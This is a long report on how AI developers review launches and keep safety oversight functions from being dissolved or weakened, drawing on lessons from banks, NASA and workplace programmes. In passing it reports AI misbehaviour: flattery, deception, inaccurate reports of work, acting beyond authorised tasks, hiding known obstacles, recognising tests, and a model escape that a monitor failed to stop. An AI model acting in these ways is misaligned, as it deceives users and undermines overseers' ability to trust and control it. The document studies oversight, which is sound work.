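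A reviewer should assign the tier, because a team in a hurry will describe almost any change as small. Small changes can have large effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and agreeing with nearly anything. The company withdrew the update within days. It later wrote that automated tests and user trials had looked good, that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that launching anyway had been the wrong call. It promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Under the table's rules, an update would move into full review if a tester raised a doubt like that.

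Releases of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, belong in the top tier however harmless the model seems. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed one without setting a new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, as saying "This one can't be deprecated." A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a flattering chatbot from its own service within a week.

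A reviewer can start with the kinds of evidence developers already publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, avoiding deception of users, unintended communication between agents, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on internal coding work. If the team submits results under the same headings each time, the reviewer can compare them with the previous model's to see where the new one is worse. The reviewer should rerun a few tests without telling the team which, and add at least one the team has never seen.

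Results are often unclear, and an unclear result in a launch review should keep the model at its current stage. When OpenAI tested Astra in the summer of 2026, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company responded, without proof that the model was dangerous, by expanding its testing and pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts works the same way. Teams will hate having models held back over unclear results if reviewers are slow, which is another reason to settle the staffing first.

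Review criteria need protection from changes by the people who have to meet them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time a model reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that its policy at the time lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the promise had covered. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the new policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. A marked-up document on its website discussed the change, but the main version history did not flag it.

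There is a good argument for letting companies revise their rules often. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to a product's first version, which a company tests and improves. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies revise their frameworks frequently and settle open questions. Waiting for mature methods could take decades. A review procedure can allow frequent revision if changes to a pass mark apply from the next model onward and the company records the old mark, the new mark and the reason for the change. A team that wants a lower mark for a model it has already tested should have to go through the appeal.

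Appeals have to be quick, or managers will avoid them as they would any other queue. The company should also record each one. If ten appeals succeed in a year, either the officer's standards are wrong or the chief executive no longer backs them, and directors can find out which only if they have that record.

Approval often comes with conditions, and these tend to lapse after launch. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it planned to offer a version with fewer refusals on hacking questions only to a small, separately approved group. A month later, someone on the oversight team should check who actually has that access.

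The function should look for launches that skipped review. Once a month, a reviewer can compare the records of which models are running, and for whom, with the list of approvals. When a use has no matching approval, the reviewer asks the manager what happened before reporting it to the board committee. If the manager says the wait was too long and the figures confirm it, the function has to shorten its queue before it seeks consequences for anyone.

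### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that people expected several announcements there. The company had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September.

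*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It deceived people more often, and in some tests it did not accurately say what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either area. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it was better in other ways, including a fix for what OpenAI called "model laziness". A reviewer working from a single overall score might therefore have passed it.

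Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear from the coverage who made it, which limits what an overseer can learn from the case. If Jain's staff refused and Altman accepted their refusal, the review process worked under pressure, but if Altman made the decision himself, the outcome depended on his judgement that week.

OpenAI had reasons besides safety to refuse. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside checks. Customers also already had a model less than a month old. But refusing still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day. OpenAI reduced its loss by keeping the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. Reviewers can offer this option to make a refusal easier to accept.

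OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks with tools, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this fault, headed "Blocker Deception".

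The quoted summary gives no separate result for staying within authorised tasks, only the general finding of similar behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers suggests telling the model to ask when a task's scope changes a lot and to check in before doing anything irreversible. That is useful advice, but it doesn't show how often the model oversteps without such instructions.

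OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, then released another that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. The two decisions may be consistent, since the later fault could be much smaller, but an outsider cannot tell without knowing the pass mark. Equal scores may also make the newer model look better than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was under test, and thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so that a similar score means the company is losing ground. A review that compares each model with the last one therefore also needs a fixed minimum, because a series of small declines could each look acceptable.

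### A fixed period before use

Once a company has announced a launch date, testing time is the easiest thing to cut. One defence is a waiting period that cannot be shortened to meet a launch date. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, which Dario Amodei announced with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The wait starts when training ends, and even safety researchers exempt from it may use the model only once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

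Amodei mainly wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen it. The delay also gives human researchers time to study the new model, but it ends on the fifteenth day regardless of whether anyone has examined the model or what they found. To guarantee a review, Anthropic would have to require a named person's approval to end the delay.

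The 14-day period is also short because requests wait in a queue. A two-week review fits only if reviewers start on the day training ends, and when reviewers are busy half the time, the average request waits two weeks before anyone opens it. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, leaves far more room. Even when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, the wait and the review together average 70 days. Anthropic could make the 14-day period work by reserving reviewers in advance, since it knows roughly when a training run will end.

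Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps the rule. Its author runs coding agents under written instructions, and one of them twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. He regards written rules as requests and considers only restrictions built into the software binding. Anthropic could address much of this objection by blocking capabilities researchers' accounts from using the new model until the period ends and letting METR's evaluators read the access logs.

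The exemption for safety work is harder to enforce with software, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next model. The same experiment can therefore count as safety research or capabilities research. A reviewer from outside the research team should decide which it is before the experiment starts, and record the reason.

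## Why safety teams at AI companies have been dissolved

A company can end its safety reviews without breaking any review rules by closing the team that does them. Between November 2022 and February 2026, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed six well-known teams that worked on the ethics or safety of AI. Google's Ethical AI team had already lost both its leaders. Most of these teams did research or gave advice and were not strictly oversight functions, but their closures are the closest public evidence of how such functions end.

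### OpenAI's three teams

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The amount was therefore fixed, though many people took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's machines. If the company's capacity had doubled every year since, the same amount would have been 10% of the total by mid-2024 and 2.5% by mid-2026.

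OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently did not get the computing power it had been promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. By August, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left the company, by Daniel Kokotajlo's count. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

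OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies that would help the company and society. Brundage wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his outside work. They did not quarrel publicly, but the company moved his staff to other teams instead of appointing a successor.

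OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team the month before, led by Joshua Achiam, who reported directly to Sam Altman. Platformer reported in February 2026 that the company had reassigned the team's six or seven members. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and described the team as a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. Achiam became chief futurist and had left by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

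OpenAI denies having closed a fourth team, Preparedness, so the table below omits it. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he moved to work on AI that improves itself.

### Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and Google treated this as a resignation, though she says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper had not met the company's bar for publication. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues'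 private data out of the company. The team continued under new management.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of the meeting where the reorganisation was announced, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team there was great pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When someone asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures would remain the same. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. Members had warned that an image generator for Bing could harm artists. They told Platformer that Microsoft began testing it with the public without the safeguards they had proposed, but the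 company said it had changed the tool to address their concerns.

Twitter's machine learning ethics team had published research showing that the company's algorithms amplified right-leaning politicians. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff a week later. According to CNBC, only one member of the ethics team kept their job. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before putting its ideas into practice.

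| Team | Closed | Size | Reported to | Formal power | Last known dispute | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-led by the chief scientist | None over releases | Computing power and priorities | Closer integration with research |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Advice | Its head's freedom to publish | Its head's departure |
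| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Six or seven | Chief executive | None | None reported | Routine reorganisation |
| Google Ethical AI | Leaders left December 2020 and February 2021; team continued | Not disclosed | Google Research | None over products | A research paper, then the handling of documents | A resignation, then a breach of conduct rules |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | March 2023 | About 30, later seven | Vice-president for AI | Advice | Image generator | More of the work moves into product teams |
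| Twitter machine learning ethics | November 2022 | Not disclosed | Engineering | Research and advice | None reported | Company-wide losses |
| Meta Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not disclosed | Not clear by 2023 | Advice | None reported | Staff move closer to products |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | Survived | Not disclosed | Legal and corporate affairs | Company-wide standard; review of sensitive uses | None reported | Not applicable |

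### Why Microsoft kept one of its two teams

Microsoft is the best comparison because, under the same chief executive, it closed one AI ethics body and kept another. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which it had set up in 2019 inside its legal and corporate affairs division. The office writes the standard that product teams must follow and reviews uses of AI that could seriously affect people. Microsoft reported in 2024 that staff had submitted more than 900 such cases, about 300 of them in 2023. In 2022 the company withdrew a tool it had claimed could detect emotions in people's faces.

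If the office had disappeared, there would have been nowhere to send those cases, and the lawyers would have noticed at once. When Ethics and Society closed, product teams lost some help but could still launch. The office also reported to people whose main concern was legal risk, while Ethics and Society answered to an executive under pressure to ship. So a new oversight function can best protect itself by becoming a step in work that another team is required to do.

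The office may have survived for other reasons, such as the standing of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who runs the division it belongs to. Its survival is also a modest achievement, since the office already existed when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, a gap her team had filled.

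Eight cases can't establish much more than this. None of the closed teams had the power to stop a launch, so the cases don't show whether that power protects a team or makes it a target. Reporting to the chief executive did not prevent the closure of Mission Alignment, but that team had only six or seven people and no reviews to run. A new owner who dismisses half the staff would probably close almost any team. Reporters also cover closures, especially when famous people leave angry, but rarely write about teams that continue. Six closures in a little over three years is about 5% a year if the industry had 40 such teams, which may be no worse than for other corporate teams, but nearly 20% a year if it had only ten.

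### The case for spreading safety staff among product teams

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all gave versions of the same reasonable argument for their reorganisations, that safety staff are more effective when they work alongside engineers. A separate team hears about products late and knows them less well, and other staff may leave ethical concerns to it. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers can change a design before the model is trained. Meta told staff that its reorganisation would help its safety work keep up with the growth of its AI products.

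The interview studies and Microsoft's security programme support part of this. But the programme's advisers belonged to a central group, so they had a manager outside the product team and colleagues who would notice if they stopped speaking up.

The closures removed that central group or left its work to another part of the company. At OpenAI, specialists in biology and hacking still report to one head of safety, which keeps part of the benefit of a central group. Leike complained about chips and priorities, and moving his researchers into other teams did not obviously give them more chips or make their work a higher priority. No company has published what its dispersed staff worked on a year later, so the claim that spreading them out works better is untested. The timing also weakens the claim, because companies tended to cite the advantages of integration during layoffs or just after a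 team's leaders had resigned.

An overseer facing such a plan can ask management to put numbers to it before the change and again six months later:

- how many people spend most of their time on safety
- how much computing power they control
- how many reviews they finished, and how many changed a launch
- who, by name, can still refuse a release

If management can't name anybody for the last item, it is closing the function, whatever it calls the change.

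### How Anthropic's rules loosened

A company can also keep a safety function while weakening its rules. Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Officer and given staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust more ways to check decisions, but it has withdrawn the promise that gave its Responsible Scaling Policy force. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version also committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. That commitment ended with the February 2026 rewrite.

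Anthropic made smaller changes first. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under third-level protections, it dropped the requirement that those protections stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Some of this was reasonable, since rushed tests are worse. Still, Anthropic was changing rules when they had become hard to meet.

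Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite were more serious. It had expected a model to cross a danger threshold clearly, but its tests left it unable to tell whether one had. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that did not prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but it dropped the promise openly, which was more honest.

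The other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy also includes the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Arguments that rivals will not wait have little bearing on whether a company loses control of its own models.

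Critics saw Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments the company abandoned include a pledge not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious public goals work better. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals can push a company to work harder, but nobody can use a missed goal to stop a training run.

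In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to. Judgement arguably did what the old promise to pause was meant to do, but in this case the chief executive wanted the pause. The promise mattered for cases when the chief executive did not, because an officer who wanted to stop could point to the company's published commitment. Now the officer has to win the argument on its merits, probably against people with a launch date to meet.

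A board can limit this kind of drift by requiring a report from the safety officer before it votes on any revision. The report should state what the old text would have required for the current model and the next one, and which of those requirements the new text removes. Directors may still have good reason to approve the revision, but they will know which requirements they are dropping.

### Leaving, and what it can achieve

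David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of its safety reports, oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped to draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an article in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

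Robinson objected to releasing models by trial and error, because a company that learns from failures has to have some, and he thinks the next ones could be too large to learn from. One of his examples, which the Israeli newspaper Globes summarises, was the September escape, in which the monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as it should have. He wanted companies to borrow from nuclear power, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster, as Constantin (2026) summarises his argument in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He also wanted new science that could show models will behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems. Mint quotes both proposals at length.

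OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which gives some support to the first claim. But Robinson complained that the company finds its problems too late, and pausing after an escape doesn't address that.

He admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". They have still sometimes worked. Eleven days after Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee, though Altman was at first a member. When Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", colleagues who stayed backed him in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with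 our lives'*, thought this set Coxon's case apart from earlier ones. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Staff had been pressing for a slowdown since the Hugging Face attack, so Coxon probably hastened the essay more than he caused it.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He said that he had engaged in motivated reasoning himself, believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI meant to be safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above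 all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

The case for staying depends on what the person can do with that access. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and has stayed. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, says many of his former colleagues feel torn. If they stop, less conscientious people take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The argument about replacements could be true even though it is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job. If every worried employee had left OpenAI by the spring of 2026, nobody would have sent the emails that later showed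 the executives had been told about unmonitored tests.

Bengio's argument applies most strongly to researchers whose methods make the next model easier to sell. It applies much less to a reviewer who can refuse a release, because if that reviewer leaves, management may appoint somebody more agreeable. A reviewer whose refusals management always overturns is in a position closer to the researchers', and their presence also improves the company's reputation.

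Some places are also better than others for people who leave a safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He was joining METR because he doubts that the public will support restraint while it cannot see what happens inside AI labs. A resignation essay usually gets a week of attention, but someone who moves to an evaluator or a regulator keeps using what they know.

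When they take the job, an overseer should decide what would make them leave and tell one person they trust, because after two years of small compromises almost anything can look tolerable. Good reasons to leave include an order to sign a safety report they believe is false, or a board committee's refusal to hear an objection. When that point comes, they should put the objection to the committee in writing and ask for a reply by a fixed date, since threatening to leave may achieve more than leaving. They should also get legal advice on what they may say afterwards, and hand over their open cases. If the mandate lets the committee appoint the overseer, they should press it to choose a successor before they go.

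## What has kept oversight alive in other industries

AI companies have not had safety teams long enough to show which arrangements last. Banks, NASA and large American employers have spent decades setting up offices to check their own managers, and researchers have studied what became of those offices.

### Risk officers at American banks

A trader can earn a large bonus from a bet that pays well in most years and ruins the bank in a bad one. Banks therefore employ risk managers, the second of the auditors' three lines, to limit what traders may do. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested the sceptical view that banks appoint risk managers to please regulators while the trading desks keep the power. It studied 72 listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007.

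Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank on six points, using its public filings from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average bank's committee. They combined the six into one index with principal component analysis, which weights the points to capture as much of their variation as possible.

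They compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the step from an average bank to the top sixth, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. In a stricter test, they compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, to rule out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation. The same rise was then associated with 13.2% lower tail risk. For an average bank, that means losing about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%, a useful reduction but not enough to save a reckless bank.

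Having a chief risk officer cannot explain much of this. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. The remaining differences between banks were mostly in the officer's rank and pay and in the board's committee. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the banks had the officer among their five best-paid executives.

The study has weaknesses. Companies disclose only their top five salaries, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume a figure for many risk officers. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer, even if the promotion didn't cause the cut. Further tests persuaded them that this didn't fully explain their results, though they admit the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also didn't clearly establish how a strong risk function would reduce risk. Banks with strong risk functions seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but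 the difference was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled more fully for bank size.

The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards, so a bad experience does not guarantee reform. A strong risk function was associated with higher share returns only during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Investors apparently gave banks no credit for it in ordinary years, so a risk officer may get shareholders' support only once losses have begun.

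### NASA after Challenger and after Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The commission that investigated recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, with authority over safety across the agency and staff independent of the programmes. NASA created the office that July, but its head never got direct authority over the safety staff at the space centres. In 1990 the government's auditors warned that the centres' safety offices drew most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, and recommended paying for safety centrally. NASA still had not done so when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven.

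The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a system in which NASA's programmes bought safety services from its centres, so a programme short of money could buy fewer of them. One official in Houston held four roles spanning the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of their own activities. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the insulating foam that had hit Columbia's wing during launch.

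After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a model designed for debris 400 times smaller. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem.

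Exceptions had piled up in the same way. NASA listed 4,222 component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

The investigators wanted NASA to take control of the shuttle's technical requirements away from the people responsible for its schedule. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or launch dates. It would be responsible for the requirements, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly.

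SUBSAFE is the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding and helping them recover if they do. The Navy started it two months after the USS Thresher sank in 1963, and limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent checkers had certified the vessel. A programme manager who wants an exception needs approval from both the organisation that sets the requirements and the one that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few exceptions, largely protects the programme from budget cuts and trains its engineers on past sinkings.

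The investigators also admired the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years. If nobody offers a dissenting opinion, its managers must examine the question critically themselves. Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that certifies rockets for the US Air Force. Of the launches it checked, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

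These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the investigators chose organisations that had succeeded and could not say how many others with the same structure had failed. The Air Force may also have flown more reliable rockets to begin with. The evidence from inside NASA is stronger, because auditors described the funding problem 13 years before Columbia and the investigators found it still there.

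NASA at first made substantial changes. The chief engineer appointed "warrant holders", individual experts who controlled the requirements for one system or discipline. On human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and headquarters paid for their time. NASA (2004) also reported that a new engineering and safety centre was running independent tests. SpaceRef reported that an outside task group judged NASA to have met the intent of the management recommendations. Space.com's *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reported that some of the group's members were less satisfied. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, it shed another piece of foam, which weighed nearly a pound.

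In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, dropped the warrant holders and gave their authority to the existing engineering departments. He kept three separate certifications before a flight: engineers certified that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety staff certified that the manager had complied. Managers still could not change a safety requirement, but engineers who worked on the projects now belonged to the departments that held the authority. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the agency was again assessing whether that authority needed independent funding.

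After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. It had lost two crews in 113 flights, or about 1.8%, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two times in three without any reform.

In February 2026 NASA reclassified the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had left two astronauts stranded on the International Space Station, as its most serious kind of mishap (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* says that investigators heard of colleagues berating safety engineers with their microphones muted and ignoring dissent. NASA had not called the flight a mishap at the time, though its cost exceeded the $2 million threshold more than a hundredfold. Jared Isaacman, the current administrator,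 blamed concern for the programme's reputation. A new leader has some incentive to criticise previous ones, but if the account is right, NASA's separate chains of authority did not make it safe for engineers to disagree.

### Assigned responsibility in 708 workplaces

Workplace diversity programmes raise the same organisational problem as safety oversight of reactors and rockets. Senior managers announce a goal, but the people below them have production targets to meet and little reason to change. Researchers can count the results of a diversity goal every year, unlike those of a safety goal.

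*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combines employers' annual reports to the US government with interviews about their personnel policies. It covers 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data for each. It compares each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, adjusting for national trends and for changes in size, industry and the local labour market. The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted each programme. A dash means no statistically clear change.

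| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan, with goals and a responsible officer | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |

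The first three programmes assign responsibility to somebody, and only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. Training, the most popular programme that the government did not require, had no useful effect on average. Kalev and colleagues expected this from the theory of decoupling, because people tend to neglect a goal in favour of daily work when it is everyone's responsibility and no one's main job.

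Some of the weaker programmes also worked when the employer had made someone responsible. At those employers, mentoring was associated with about 35% higher odds for black women, and training with a modest gain for white women. Mentoring was associated with no clear change for black women where no one had been made responsible.

The changes were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8% of managers, and the data don't show whether any of them reached the top. Many of the adoption dates came from personnel managers' memories or files. A new chief executive might also have set up a committee and promoted more women for the same reason, and comparing a workplace with itself over time can't rule that out.

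### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

| Condition | Banks | NASA and the Navy | Diversity programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person with time and rank | Four of the six points in the index | NASA gave one official four conflicting roles; the Navy's reactor director stays at least eight years | Full-time staff helped all three groups |
| Money the checked project does not control | Not measured | Absent at NASA before both accidents; the Navy largely protects it | Not measured |
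| Access to the top | An active, experienced board committee | NASA's safety chief had it from 1986, but lacked authority over local staff | Not tested separately |
| Control over rules and exceptions | Not measured | The shuttle programme controlled both; the Navy separates them from the programme | Not measured |
| Outside inspection | No comparison, since all the banks had supervisors | Outsiders warned NASA repeatedly, with little result | Government reviews went with gains for white women and black men |

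Only the first condition has support from all three kinds of evidence. The evidence for independent funding comes mainly from NASA's history, which is persuasive but covers only one agency. Access to the head of the organisation looks insufficient alone, because NASA's safety chief could speak to the administrator while the local safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

Outside inspection seems to have worked better where inspectors had more power over the organizations they inspected. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress created a panel of outside experts to advise NASA. In 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and it found no unacceptable new risk. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reported that all nine members resigned after the Columbia investigation. The auditors of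 1990 were right about the funding, but NASA could ignore them. The employers that Kalev and colleagues studied faced inspectors and courts with more power over them. The odds for white women rose by about 8% after a government compliance review and by about 15% after a discrimination lawsuit.

A harder conflict is over how independent overseers should be. The Columbia investigators wanted an authority with no connection to cost or schedule. Kim, Kalev and Dobbin, in later work on diversity programmes, concluded that the failed programmes treated managers as the source of the problem, while task forces and recruitment drives succeeded because they engaged managers in finding solutions. An overseer who follows only the Columbia investigators' advice may write correct rules but have no support among engineers.

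However, the two findings concern different decisions. Promoting more women takes thousands of small choices by hundreds of managers, which nobody can make for them. Waiving a safety requirement is a single decision, and the manager whose launch depends on the waiver should not make it. An AI developer could have researchers and product managers serve on a task force that looks for ways to shorten reviews or cut false alarms, while letting only the safety officer grant exceptions.

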